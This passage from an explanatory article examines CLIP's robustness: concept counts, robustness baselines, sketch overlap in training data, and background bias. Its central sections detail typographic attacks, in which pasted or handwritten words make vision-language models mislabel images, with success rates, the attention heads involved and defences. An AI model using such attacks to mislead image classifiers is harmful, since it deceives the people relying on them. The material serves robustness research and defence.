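But two of the three ImageNet-Captions models were also rich in concepts, and neither was robust. The one trained on titles alone scored 25% on ImageNet and 9% on the shifted images, exactly as the formula predicts. Low accuracy doesn't explain this, because a CLIP model with the same architecture was robust despite scoring only 36% on ImageNet. It learned from 12 million captioned web images and scored 27% on the shifted images, 14 points above the prediction.

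The third ImageNet-Captions model was trained on titles, descriptions and tags. It encoded barely more concepts than an ordinary ResNet-50, even though its training pictures were almost the same as the other two models'. So the text seems to affect how many concepts a model encodes, while the pictures determine how robust it is. This goes against the prediction that captions make a model more robust if they give it more concepts.

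Crabbé and colleagues did find something that only the robust models had. In most of them, a few numbers in each embedding were far larger than the rest. The researchers call these outlier features and detect them with kurtosis, a measure of how extreme the extreme values are. For an embedding *h* of *d* numbers, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, it is

$$\text{kurtosis}(h)=\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\left(\frac{h_i-\mu}{\sigma}\right)^4$$

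The fourth power lets a few large values dominate the sum. Numbers that follow a bell curve score about 3, as did the ordinary classifiers and the ImageNet-Captions models. The two CoCa models scored 12.0 and 15.5, which fell to 3.6 and 4.6 after further training on ImageNet. Outlier features don't necessarily cause robustness, though. Crabbé and colleagues suspect that both result from training on large and varied data.

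### What counting concepts can't settle

The count is strong evidence against the idea that having more concepts is enough by itself to make a model more robust. It is much weaker evidence about whether a robust model's decisions depend on the right concepts. Crabbé and colleagues also removed directions from the models, starting with those that had the least influence on the answer. Keeping about 20% of the directions was typically enough to preserve both accuracy and effective robustness. A count over all directions therefore includes many concepts that the model does not need for its decisions.

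Matching a Broden concept is also an easier test than the one CLIP's Spider-Man neuron passed. "Swirly" and "pink" describe local appearance, so a direction that encodes them may be a pixel-level feature. Even for "flower", the count doesn't show that one direction responds to a photographed flower, a drawn one and the written word. The ImageNet-Captions models could therefore encode many Broden concepts and still lack concept representations that cover drawings.

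A more direct test would be to find the features in a robust CLIP model that respond to both photographs and drawings, then switch them off. If accuracy fell much further on sketches than on photographs, that would be good evidence that concepts contribute to the robustness. The removal experiment doesn't provide this evidence, because it selected directions by their influence rather than by what they represent.

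### Whether the reference test favours CLIP

Researchers also disagree about how much robustness needs explaining. Effective robustness uses ImageNet as the reference for familiar images, but CLIP didn't train on ImageNet. In *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) compared models trained on ImageNet with CLIP models trained on YFCC-15M, using ImageNet-V2 as the shifted test. The YFCC models generally appeared more robust when ImageNet was the reference, but the ImageNet models mostly appeared more robust when the reference was a test set drawn from YFCC.

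Each group looks good when the reference is the other group's home ground. A model does relatively badly on a reference test that it didn't train for, which lowers the prediction for its shifted accuracy and makes its actual result look impressive. Shi and colleagues proposed predicting from both reference tests at once:

$$\hat a_{\text{shifted}}=\operatorname{logit}^{-1}\big(w_1\operatorname{logit}(a_1)+w_2\operatorname{logit}(a_2)+b\big)$$

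Here *a*<sub>1</sub> and *a*<sub>2</sub> are a model's accuracies on the two reference tests, and the researchers fit the weights *w*<sub>1</sub>, *w*<sub>2</sub> and the constant *b* to many models. The line becomes a plane, and models from both groups lie close to it, so CLIP's advantage shrinks. The same happened with models trained on ImageNet and models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures. On one shifted version of CIFAR-10, the ImageNet models' average effective robustness fell from 3.9 points to 0.6.

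If accuracy on two ordinary tests predicts accuracy on unfamiliar pictures, a model's training data may account for most of the difference between 72% and 35%, leaving less for concepts to explain. However, the YFCC test is rougher than ImageNet, because Shi and colleagues took its labels automatically from captions. Whatever explains the difference, someone who needs a model to label sketches should still prefer CLIP, since it is more accurate.

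### Sketches in the training data

Sketches are unfamiliar to a model that has seen only photographs, but probably not to CLIP, because it learned from the web, which has many sketches. Radford and colleagues checked CLIP's training data for copies of test pictures. Across 35 data sets, the median overlap was 2.2%, and no test score appeared to have gained more than 0.6 points from it.

But a training picture can be very similar to a test picture without being a copy. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, measured how similar test images were to those in LAION-400M, a public set of about 400 million captioned web images. CLIP correctly labelled 35% of the test sketches that had no close match in the training data, and up to 69% of those with a duplicate in it.

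The researchers then added ImageNet's training pictures to a deduplicated version of the data set. For each test sketch, they removed every web image that resembled it more closely than anything in ImageNet did. This removed 8.3 million of about 200 million images. A CLIP model trained on the rest scored 44.8% on ImageNet-Sketch, compared with 50.2% for one trained without this removal. An ImageNet-trained model with the same accuracy on ordinary photographs would have scored roughly 14%. Close look-alikes therefore explained only a small part of CLIP's advantage.

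A year later, some of the same researchers found that at least 6.4% of the remaining images were drawings, paintings or other renditions (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*). The sketches most similar to the test had been removed, but CLIP could still learn from the other renditions what sketches look like in general. The earlier result is therefore weaker evidence that CLIP has general concepts than it seemed.

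This time they tried to remove the whole category. They labelled 19,000 web images by hand, used most of these to train classifiers that distinguish photographs from renditions, and kept only images that the classifiers sorted with high confidence. They also cleaned the test sets, several of which turned out to mix the two. Then they trained CLIP on three sets of 57 million images:

| Training images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
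|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample of web images | 37.0% | 39.6% |

When CLIP was trained only on photographs, without renditions such as drawings, its accuracy on most rendition tests was only about 40% of that of a model trained on the same number of ordinary web images. This ratio hardly changed between 4 million and 57 million training images, so more photographs are unlikely to close the gap. The photograph-only model kept all of its effective robustness on unusual photographs, such as those in ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, so varied photographs do seem to prepare a model for unusual ones.

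People recognise line drawings easily, but CLIP mostly can't unless it has also trained on drawings. This is the strongest evidence against the hope that reasoning in concepts makes a model robust to unforeseen changes.

CLIP may do more than memorise each style. In a further experiment, Mayilvahanan and colleagues added renditions to photograph sets of different sizes. Models that had seen more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy on renditions. Something they learned from photographs carried over to drawings, as one would expect if both rely on shared concepts. Training on drawings may also teach a model to form features that cover both drawings and photographs, in which case the data and the concepts would both be part of the explanation.

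The 2023 study suggests testing this by checking whether CLIP can combine concepts it learned separately. Suppose a model was trained on photographs of dogs, photographs of cats and sketches of cats, but never on a sketch of a dog. If it has separate representations of "dog" and "sketch", it should still recognise a sketch of a dog. Mayilvahanan and colleagues did not settle this question, because they removed only the training images most similar to the test images and kept many other sketches.

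### Pictures unlike anything on the web

The web contains so many styles of image that it is hard to find one that is new to CLIP. Radford and colleagues found an exception in MNIST's handwritten digits. CLIP scored only 88% on them, worse than a simple linear classifier working directly on the pixels, and the researchers found almost no similar images in CLIP's training data. They concluded that CLIP does little to solve the problem of brittle generalisation, and mostly avoids it by training on so much data that few images are unfamiliar.

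*LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test made of deliberately unfamiliar images. The older standard test, ImageNet-C, adds flaws such as blur and noise to photographs, but these flaws are already common in photographs on the web. LAION-C uses six stranger distortions. Mosaic, for example, replaces each tile of an image with a small picture of roughly the same average colour, so that the object is visible only when the image is seen as a whole. Stickers covers most of the object with patches of other photographs. The task is to sort the images into 16 broad classes, such as "dog" or "boat", and 19 people did it under laboratory conditions.

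| Model or people | All six distortions | Mosaic | Stickers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-G, the best model overall | 67.5% | 48.8% | 53.4% |
| OpenAI's large CLIP, further trained on ImageNet | 57.8% | 52.6% | 22.4% |
| Best person on each distortion | 55.2% | 58.0% | 35.7% |
| GPT-4o | 54.1% | 42.8% | 36.5% |
| Average person | 47.0% | 50.8% | 29.1% |
| ResNet-50, trained only on ImageNet | 19.9% | 28.0% | 7.0% |

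Models trained on huge collections can evidently handle some images that their training hardly prepared them for. The large CLIP model was almost three times as accurate as the ResNet-50 and did better than the average person. GPT-4o, an older multimodal language model, was close to the best human results. These results are better than the experiment with photographs and drawings would suggest. However, the CLIP models in this test had received further training on ImageNet, so their results don't measure zero-shot CLIP.

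The results don't show that captions are the reason. A medium-sized network trained on a larger labelled version of ImageNet scored 47.1%, ahead of a medium-sized CLIP model with 36.4%, though the CLIP model also divided its images into coarser patches. Familiarity with the distortions still made a large difference. When Li and colleagues trained one CLIP-based model on them, its accuracy rose from 45.2% to 80.6% on Mosaic and from 24.6% to 67.4% on Stickers. This suggests that the distorted pictures contained enough information for much higher accuracy, but the model couldn't use it before that training.

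High accuracy on these images also doesn't mean a model recognises the object as a person would. Li and colleagues compared which pictures people and models got wrong and found only modest agreement, between 0.15 and 0.45 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. At its strongest setting, Stickers hides about 92% of the object, yet some models still gave the right answer more often than people did. The researchers think these models were probably using the background that remained visible.

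## Why written words can override what a picture shows

The apple labelled "iPod" appeared in a single photograph. To measure how often such attacks work, Goh and colleagues pasted short texts onto 1,000 ImageNet photographs, using the same eight positions and style of lettering each time. They counted an attack as successful if it changed CLIP's top answer to the intended class.

| Text added | Class aimed for | Pixels changed | Success rate |
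|---|---|---|---|
| trash | waste container | 7.59% | 95.4% |
| shark | great white shark | 8.33% | 62.2% |
| meow | Siamese cat | 8.44% | 46.5% |
| $$$ | piggy bank | 6.99% | 36.4% |

The researchers picked these texts because they worked, so a random word would probably succeed less often. They found "trash", "meow" and the dollar signs by looking for neurons that respond to writing, and "shark" by trying out short class names. A match between the written word and the spelling of a class name can't be the whole explanation, because no ImageNet class is named "meow", yet the word made the model label nearly half of the photographs as Siamese cats.

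The confusion between words and things must already be present in the image encoder's output, so the text encoder isn't the cause either. For these figures, Goh and colleagues used a linear classifier fitted to ImageNet's labels. This classifier works from the image encoder's output and never compares it with text.

### How a small change produces a confident mistake

In zero-shot classification, a modest change in the embedding can completely reverse the answer. Take some invented numbers. A photograph of an apple has a similarity of 0.26 to "a photo of an apple" and 0.20 to "a photo of an iPod". If CLIP multiplies similarities by 100 before the softmax, the odds in favour of the apple are about 400 to 1:

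$$\frac{p(\text{apple})}{p(\text{iPod})}=\exp\big(100\times(0.26-0.20)\big)=e^{6}\approx 403$$

Sticking the note on the apple lowers the image's similarity to "apple" to 0.22 and raises its similarity to "iPod" to 0.27. The gap of 0.05 now favours "iPod", with odds of *e*<sup>5</sup>, or about 150 to 1.

Neither similarity has moved by more than 0.07, but the odds have shifted by a factor of about 60,000. CLIP's confidence in the wrong answer is therefore a poor measure of how much of the apple is left in the embedding. In this example, the photograph still matches "apple" better than it matched "iPod" before the note was added.

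### CLIP on the Stroop test

*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports that the Stroop effect in people has held up through half a century of replications and depends on having learned to read. CLIP also learned to read, as a by-product of matching images with captions. Goh and colleagues reported that it made many errors on the Stroop task, and a later study measured these errors in detail.

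In *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision–Language Models*, Teker, Xiao and colleagues (2026) printed ten colour words in each of ten ink colours. In 90 of the 100 images, the word named a different colour from the ink. CLIP had to choose among ten descriptions of each image. It chose correctly for 97.8% of these 90 images when the descriptions were about the word, as in "The text says red", but for only 20% when they were about the ink. SigLIP-2, a related model with a different training objective, identified every word correctly but got the ink right only 5% to 6% of the time.

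CLIP can identify the ink colour. When the researchers scrambled the words into strings such as "GRIV", about 78% of its answers matched the ink. The interference evidently comes mainly from legible words with a competing meaning, rather than from the mere presence of letters.

Teker and colleagues looked for the reason in CLIP's embeddings by estimating the direction in which each word and each ink colour shifts them. The shifts for words were about twice as large as those for colours and more distinct from one another. The colour shifts pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.79. Subtracting one word's shift from an embedding and adding another's made CLIP match the embedding to the new word every time. The same operation on colours worked in only 37% of cases, although the researchers caution that their method may underestimate how well CLIP encodes colour.

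The comparison with people is loose, because people still usually name the right colour. Written words also don't always override colour in CLIP. Teker and colleagues generated more realistic pictures, including a green "STOP" sign and a red "EXIT" sign. CLIP favoured the description of the colour for the "STOP" sign, but the word for the "EXIT" sign. It seems to follow the stronger cue, which on a plain background is usually the word.

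### Where the network reads

Many CLIP models use a vision transformer as their image encoder. It cuts the image into square patches and keeps a list of numbers for each one. Another list, the class token, gathers information about the whole image and eventually becomes the embedding. At every layer, attention heads determine how much information the class token takes from each patch.

Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Dyslexify*, used this structure to find where writing enters the embedding. They took photographs from 100 ImageNet classes and wrote the name of a wrong class on each. At every layer, they then trained two probes, which are simple linear classifiers, using only the class token. They trained one to identify the object and the other to identify the written class.

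The object probe improved gradually from layer to layer. The word probe did badly throughout the first half of the network, then improved abruptly and exceeded 99% accuracy at the last layer in every model. Something in the second half of the network was evidently adding information about the word.

To find it, the researchers added text along the bottom of 10,000 other photographs and measured what share of each head's attention to the patches fell on the text. Most heads did not attend disproportionately to the text. In the smallest network, a few heads scored more than two standard deviations above the average, all in the second half of the network. The word probe's accuracy in that network began to climb steeply only after the layers containing these heads. The head with the highest score also responded to writing already in the photographs, such as watermarks and copyright notices.

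Hufe and colleagues then selected the heads that mattered for the attacks. These heads made up 4.5% to 10.1% of the total, depending on the model, and numbered 8 out of 144 in the smallest network. This specialisation has a rough counterpart in people. As *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* describes, learning to read creates a brain area selective for written words.

A head could attend to text without causing the mistake, so the researchers also intervened on these heads directly. Each head divides a total attention of 1 between the patches and the class token itself. They fixed the class token's own share at α and rescaled the rest:

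$$A^{\alpha}=\left[\alpha,\;(1-\alpha)\,\frac{A^{*}}{\lVert A^{*}\rVert}\right]$$

Here *A*\* is the head's original attention to the patches, and dividing by its total makes the shares add up to 1. Suppose a head gives 0.1 of its attention to one patch, 0.3 to another and 0.6 to the class token. Setting α to 0.4 raises the attention on the two patches to 0.15 and 0.45. Setting it to 1 leaves the patches with no attention.

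Raising α in the selected heads made the attacks less effective, and lowering it made them more effective. This is good evidence that these heads carry the written word into the embedding, and switching them off can defend against the attacks.

### Are the word and the object merged or only mixed?

If a probe can recover the written class from CLIP's last layer with over 99% accuracy, that layer contains precise information about the word on the note. Why, then, does CLIP classify the fruit as the written word?

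The network may use the same features to represent a pictured iPod and the written word "iPod", in which case no later step could tell them apart. Or it may encode them separately, and the classifier mixes them only when it turns the whole embedding into a single score per class.

The word probe can't show on its own whether information about the object survives, because it would also succeed if the word had replaced that information. Hufe and colleagues plot the object probe's accuracy without stating its final value, but their zero-shot results give a rough minimum. With a wrong class name written on the photographs, their five models still named the object in 47% to 62% of cases, compared with 74% to 85% without it. So the models keep information about the object for roughly half of the pictures or more, despite the written word.

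Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau (2022), in *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP*, had already found stronger evidence that the embedding keeps information about both the picture and the word. They took the embedding of a photograph with a word added and searched for its closest match among about 20,000 candidates. When the candidates were photographs without words, the closest match was the original photograph 90% of the time. When the candidates were pictures of words, it was the correct word 99% of the time. The added word clearly didn't erase the picture from the embedding, although the photographs could have been matched by their backgrounds rather than by the objects in them.

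CLIP's image encoder connects written words with the things they name, but only weakly. Materzyńska and colleagues used the image encoder alone to match photographs with pictures of printed class names. It chose the right name for 10.6% of ImageNet photographs and 15.6% of photographs from a collection of 365 kinds of scene. Chance is below 0.3% for both. Ordinary zero-shot classification, which uses the text encoder for the class names, scored 56.7% and 37.3% on the same tasks.

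CLIP can also read text that has no meaning. When shown a picture of a nonsense string, it picked the right string out of 20,000 in 62% of cases, compared with 76% for real words. It is unlikely to have seen the nonsense strings before, so it must have some ability to recognise letters without knowing the word.

The researchers then trained a linear projection to keep what a picture shows and discard what is written in it. A projection can only form weighted sums of the numbers in an embedding, so it can separate the two kinds of information only to the extent that they lie in different directions. It raised accuracy on photographs with an added word from 33.0% to 40.6%, but lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs from 56.7% to 50.4%. With the projection, an added word reduced accuracy by about 10 points instead of 24. A second projection, trained to keep the writing and discard the visual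 content, reduced the embedding from 512 numbers to 64. It improved CLIP's reading and left it almost unable to name objects.

Words and objects are therefore mostly mixed, with some real overlap. As a simplification, we can write the embedding of an image as the sum of a part *v* that comes from the objects shown and a part *w* that comes from the writing. Its match with a class description *t* is then roughly

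$$f(x)\cdot g(t)\;\approx\; v\cdot g(t)+w\cdot g(t)$$

Both an iPod in the picture and the written word "iPod" raise the score for the description "a photo of an iPod", and the classifier uses only the total. A probe can learn different weights for the object (*v*) and the word (*w*), but a zero-shot classifier has to use the weights from the text encoder.

Training on captions gives the model little reason to separate a written word from the object it names. Labels, signs and packaging often name the thing they are attached to, so the word is usually good evidence for the object. An encoder can learn to separate the two if it is told what the user wants. *Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* (2026) describes an image encoder that takes an instruction in words, and telling it to ignore text in the image made it more resistant to misleading stickers.

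### Handwritten notes on real objects

*SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) tested these attacks on a much wider range of models. Nine people took 1,162 photographs of everyday objects with a handwritten note beside them, covering 660 kinds of object and 206 words or phrases. Each photograph comes in three versions, with the word handwritten, covered up, or typed back in by computer. CLIP-type models have to choose between the object's name and the word on the note, so random guessing would score 50%.

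Across 99 such models, the handwritten word lowered accuracy by about 26 percentage points on average, and the typed word by 36. OpenAI's own CLIP models did especially badly. Accuracy for one of the largest fell from 99.2% to 33.9%, so it chose the word on the note about two thirds of the time.

Larger notes did more damage, and larger models were no more robust than smaller ones. Smaller patches seemed to make models more vulnerable. Among models trained on the same two billion web images, the one with 32-by-32-pixel patches scored 74.7% under attack, while those with 14- or 16-pixel patches scored between 61.9% and 70.9%. Smaller patches may make letters easier to read, although these models also differed in size.

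The evidence on training methods is weaker. SigLIP models learn to judge each image–caption pair on its own, while CLIP models learn to pick the right match from several options. Trained on the same data, two SigLIP models averaged 75.8% under attack and two CLIP models averaged 69.0%. But nearly all of that gap came from the larger model of each type, and the two smaller ones were one point apart.

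Training data made a bigger difference. Westerhoff and colleagues compared models with the same architecture that were trained on different selections from one pool of web images. The most robust model, trained on image-caption pairs whose captions overlapped with ImageNet's class names, scored 91.82% under attack. A model trained on the pairs that OpenAI's CLIP had rated as the best matches scored 71.15%.

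The parrot captions that Lin and colleagues described may explain why written words can override what a picture shows. In the web collection they studied, written text dominated the 5% of pairs with the highest CLIP scores. Selecting training data by CLIP score therefore favours pictures that contain their own captions, and the new model will learn the same bias towards text. When Lin and colleagues trained CLIP models on different subsets of the collection, parrot captions readily produced a bias towards spotting text and made the models worse at representing images in general.

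### Do the safer models simply read less well?

A model that can't read has nothing to fear from a note. Some of the robust models in SCAM may owe their scores to this rather than to any ability to distinguish a word from a thing. The full results allow a partial check, because they include models that learned from the same pool of web images for very different lengths of time. In this table, each cell gives accuracy without the word and then with the handwritten word:

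| Training examples seen | Unfiltered data | Data selected by CLIP score |
|---|---|---|
| 13 million | 74.7% → 74.3% | 76.3% → 76.6% |
| 128 million | 88.1% → 89.8% | 91.3% → 90.7% |
| 1 billion | 98.0% → 88.7% | 98.5% → 71.2% |
| 13 billion | 99.5% → 74.7% | 99.5% → 57.6% |

The models in the first two rows hardly respond to the note. They are also the worst at naming objects, so they have probably not learned to read yet. Westerhoff and colleagues tested 13 models with this little training, and none lost as much as one point. Excluding them would raise the average loss above 26 points, the figure for all 99 models.

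With more training, the models get better at recognising objects but also easier to fool. The networks in the last two rows have smaller patches, and those in the last row are also larger, so longer training isn't the only change. But model size showed no clear effect in SCAM, and patch size had an effect smaller than these drops. The two columns also show that the choice of data matters most once a model has had enough training to learn to read.

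A similar false robustness appears with speech. In *A Systematic Study of Cross-Modal Typographic Attacks on Audio-Visual Reasoning*, Chen and Ghadiyaram (2026) added misleading spoken statements to videos. On their hardest test, this raised the rate at which a model called PandaGPT gave the attacker's answer only from 25.3% to 25.8%. Chen and Ghadiyaram attribute the small change to the model's poor understanding of speech. Even without an attack, PandaGPT answered fewer than a third of the questions correctly.

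Even recent models can miss text that people read easily. *Sorry Robot, Happy Human* (İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on images in which sharp outlines spell one message and soft shading spells another. People read the shaded message in 96.3% of the full-size images, while no model read it in more than 1%. Once the images were small enough that the outlines vanished, the same models read at least 93.7% of the shaded messages. The test measured only reading, but it implies that a model can ignore a misleading word because of how the word is drawn.

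So poor reading probably explains the robustness of the most robust CLIP-type models, but it is less clear that it explains the robustness of the rest. SigLIP models did relatively well in SCAM, with most scoring between 81% and 90%, and their successor SigLIP-2 read every colour word in the Stroop test. Multimodal language models provide the strongest evidence that a model can read well and still resist the note.

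### What a language model adds

Westerhoff and colleagues showed multimodal language models the same photographs and asked which of two things each one depicted. Several of these models belong to the LLaVA family, which connects OpenAI's CLIP image encoder to an open language model. The LLaVA models in this table all have the same image encoder, and the first row shows how that encoder does in ordinary zero-shot classification:

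| Model | Without the word | With the handwritten word |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP encoder used in LLaVA | 99.2% | 33.9% |
| LLaVA, 7 billion parameters | 97.5% | 58.4% |
| LLaVA, 13 billion parameters | 98.9% | 58.0% |
| LLaVA, 34 billion parameters | 99.0% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% |

The 13-billion and 34-billion-parameter models use the same encoder, yet the loss shrinks from 41 points to 14 with the larger model. The encoder's output must therefore have already contained the information needed to name the object, and the larger language model made better use of it. LLaVA has an advantage over the plain classifier because it receives information about individual patches as well as the whole image, but the smaller LLaVA models have the same advantage.

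The 34-billion-parameter model resisted misleading text better than the 13-billion one, and it also scored higher on three tests of reading text in images. We'd expect the opposite if robust models were just poor readers. This relationship may not hold generally, since Westerhoff and colleagues cite an experiment by Kimura and colleagues in which models that read better were easier to mislead. Size alone doesn't make a model resistant either, since a Llama model with 90 billion parameters scored only 71.0%.

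Westerhoff and colleagues built a small LLaVA with a different CLIP-type encoder. On its own, this encoder lost 25 points to the notes, compared with 65 for the original encoder. But the new model still lost 44 points, about the same as the original model's 42, and it did worse on ordinary pictures. This result comes from one small model without any tuning, so it doesn't show that the encoder is unimportant. Warning the models in the question not to fall for typographic attacks made little difference.

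These models date from 2025 or earlier. By 2026, handwritten notes had become too easy a test for good models. *QuISE* (Lu, Yin and Huang, 2026) reports that GPT-4.1-mini, a small model from 2025, answered 99% of the SCAM questions correctly. GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy was only 54.8% on attacks in which a multimodal model had written misleading text to suit each picture. Three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters scored between 4.5% and 17.1% on those attacks.

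Chen and Ghadiyaram tested newer models by adding misleading text to videos. When asked which object a video showed, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the attacker's answer only 1.5% of the time and Gemini 3.7 Flash 2.6%. On WorldSense, a harder test of reasoning about sound and images together, the rates were 41.0% and 56.7%. Without the added text, each model still chose the attacker's answer about 10% of the time, so ordinary mistakes account for only some of those answers.

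The difference in difficulty plausibly explains the contrast, though the two tests differ in other ways too. Without an attack, Gemini 3.1 Pro got 97% of the object questions right and 67% of the WorldSense questions. A model that can clearly see a cat has little use for a caption, but when the picture doesn't make the answer clear, a written answer may be the best evidence available. The model has no reliable way to tell whether someone put that answer there to mislead it.

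### Does the flaw belong to abstraction?

Typographic attacks work through meaning. Lu and colleagues took 600 attacked images, altered the added text, and showed the images to two open models. The attack had reduced average accuracy from 88.9% on the clean images to 57.1%. Changing only how the text looked, for example by blurring it slightly or switching the font, raised accuracy to 64.6%. Removing the text or changing what it said raised accuracy to 86.6%. Two of the five changes in this second group removed the text entirely, so it's unsurprising that they helped, but the other three left letters in place.

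In a further experiment, Lu and colleagues replaced the misleading text with other words. Words that offered a possible but wrong answer did more harm than words unrelated to the question, which did little harm whether or not they fitted the picture.

Abstraction therefore partly explains why written words can override a picture, as Goh and colleagues argued. If a model did not connect the word "iPod" with the device, the note would not lead it to answer "iPod".

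But features that respond to both a thing and its name don't make the mistake inevitable. People have neurons that respond to both Halle Berry's face and her written name, yet they don't confuse the name with the person. In the LLaVA results, models with an identical encoder, and so identical visual concepts, differed by 27 points under attack. If abstraction alone caused the failure, they should have failed about equally often.

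Zero-shot CLIP adds up evidence from objects and evidence from writing without distinguishing the two, so it can't take into account that a user asked about a fruit and not the label on it. A language model also receives the question, and the larger ones use it well when the object is easy to see.

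## Whether concept models rely on misleading associations

Most photographs of polar bears also show snow. When a model learns from captioned photographs, snow helps it pick the caption about a polar bear, so training rewards it for treating snow as evidence of a polar bear. This association can mislead the model when a polar bear is photographed on grass.

Zero-shot CLIP adds up whatever in a picture matches a class description, whether it comes from the animal or from its surroundings. Here are some invented similarities:

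| Part of the picture | Match with "polar bear" | Match with "brown bear" |
|---|---|---|
| The bear | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| Snow | 0.03 | 0 |
| Grass | 0 | 0.02 |

On snow, the image has a CLIP similarity of 0.25 to "polar bear" and 0.21 to "brown bear." If CLIP multiplies similarities by 100, the odds favor "polar bear" by *e*<sup>4</sup>, or about 55 to 1. On grass, the similarities are 0.22 to "polar bear" and 0.23 to "brown bear," and the odds favor "brown bear" by about 2.7 to 1. This is a sensitivity error because the label changed even though the bear is the same.

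The best-known test of whether CLIP's concept of a polar bear depends on snow has proved hard to interpret.

### Polar bears on grass

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) built a test called CounterAnimal in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*. They took animal names from ImageNet's classes and downloaded the latest 300 to 800 photographs of each animal from iNaturalist, a website where people share wildlife sightings. They discarded unclear pictures and labelled the backgrounds of the rest by hand, using 14 categories such as snow, grass, water and sky.

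They then ran a medium-sized CLIP model on the photographs and kept the animals for which its accuracy varied by more than five percentage points between backgrounds. For each animal, the background on which the model did best supplied the "easy" photographs, and the one on which it did worst supplied the "hard" ones. The finished test has 45 classes, with 7,174 easy photographs and 5,926 hard ones. These are some of the results for the CLIP model that the researchers used to build it:

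| Animal | Easy background | Accuracy | Hard background | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polar bear | Snow | 97.62% | Grass | 70.91% |
| Black swan | Water | 93.63% | Earth | 68.87% |
| Flamingo | Water | 79.70% | Sky | 55.45% |
| Vulture | Sky | 87.76% | Tree | 41.84% |
| Dung beetle | Earth | 56.92% | Hand | 17.02% |

All 21 CLIP models in the main comparison did worse on the hard photographs, by between 9 and 30 points. Larger networks lost less. Among models trained on the same two billion web images, the drop was 20.0 points for a medium-sized network and 10.6 for the largest. More training data of the same kind barely helped the medium-sized network, which lost 20.9 points when trained on 400 million images and 20.0 when trained on two billion. Better data helped more, as the same network lost 16.1 points after training on DataComp, a more carefully filtered collection of about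 one billion images.

Multimodal language models were also affected. An early LLaVA model's accuracy fell from 40.1% to 30.1%, even though it only had to choose among 20 easily confused names for each animal.

The surprise was that ordinary ImageNet classifiers lost less than CLIP models did, which reverses the usual result on unfamiliar images. A medium-sized transformer trained on ImageNet lost 10.0 points, while CLIP models with the same architecture lost between 14.4 and 20.9. Part of this difference comes from overall accuracy, though, because more accurate models tend to lose less. Comparing models that do equally well on the easy photographs makes the difference smaller:

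| Model | Easy | Hard | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large CLIP, 400 million web images | 80.90% | 63.31% | 17.59 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 81.44% | 66.07% | 15.37 |
| Large CLIP, OpenAI's data | 85.38% | 70.28% | 15.10 |
| Medium-sized transformer, ImageNet | 84.97% | 74.98% | 9.99 |
| Large CLIP, DataComp | 89.29% | 79.90% | 9.39 |
| Large ConvNeXt, ImageNet | 89.12% | 81.47% | 7.65 |

In these pairs, CLIP loses about 2 to 5 points more than the ImageNet model. Wang and colleagues also report that their findings hold when they measure effective robustness, which adjusts for overall accuracy.

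### A test built from one model's failures

CounterAnimal contains these animals and backgrounds because one CLIP model did badly on them. Even if backgrounds had no influence, accuracy would vary between groups of photographs, by chance or because the groups differ in other ways. For example, flamingos photographed against the sky are probably flying, while those in water are mostly standing. Picking the best and worst group for each animal makes any such variation look like an effect of the background.

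The model used for the selection lost 30.2 points, while three CLIP models with the same architecture but different training data lost between 22.2 and 24.2. So perhaps 6 to 8 points of the original drop are specific to the selecting model, and the rest also occurs in the other three models.

The selection also makes the comparison with ImageNet classifiers unfair, because the researchers used only a CLIP model to decide which photographs counted as hard. ImageNet-A has the opposite bias, because its makers chose photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified. ImageNet classifiers have a second advantage on CounterAnimal because they trained on labelled photographs of the same kinds of animals.

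Wang and colleagues deliberately biased CounterAnimal towards CLIP's weaknesses, and argue that tests built around ImageNet models can't reveal what CLIP has learned from the web. That is a fair reason to build such a test, but the bias means that CounterAnimal is good evidence that CLIP models share certain weaknesses and much poorer evidence that ImageNet classifiers have fewer.

### How much of the gap comes from the background

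*Concept Regions Matter* (Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, 2025) examines which parts of a photograph CLIP's answers depend on, because a drop in accuracy doesn't show that the background caused it.

Their method groups image patches with similar embeddings into regions, such as the animal and the water around it. It then stops the network from attending to one region at a time and measures how far the image's similarity to a label falls:

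$$\Delta s_k = s - s_k$$

Here *s* is the original similarity and *s<sub>k</sub>* is the similarity without region *k*. A larger drop from *s* to *s<sub>k</sub>* means the label depends more on that region. A separate model outlines the animal, and the researchers count a mistake as background-driven if the regions that the wrong label depends on overlap mainly with the background.

The CLIP model they examined mislabelled 32.1% of CounterAnimal's easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones. But backgrounds caused a similarly small share of the mistakes in each group, 6.23% for the easy photographs and 7.26% for the hard ones. In about 60% of all mistakes, the model confused the animal with a similar one, such as a jaguar with a cheetah. Correct answers could also depend on the background. For example, the model recognised a water ouzel, a bird that lives by streams, from the water around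 it.

Multiplying these figures shows that background-driven mistakes occur on 2.0% of all easy photographs and 3.4% of all hard ones. By this method, backgrounds account for only 1.4 points of the 14.5-point gap between the groups, or about a tenth.

That is probably an underestimate. In the earlier example of the polar bear on grass, the bear itself supplies 0.21 of the 0.23 supporting the wrong answer, "brown bear". A map of what supports that answer would highlight the animal, so the mistake would count as a confusion between similar animals. But the same bear on snow would have been labeled correctly. Although the method can detect grass that supports a wrong answer, it can't detect that the image lacks the snow that would have supported the right one.

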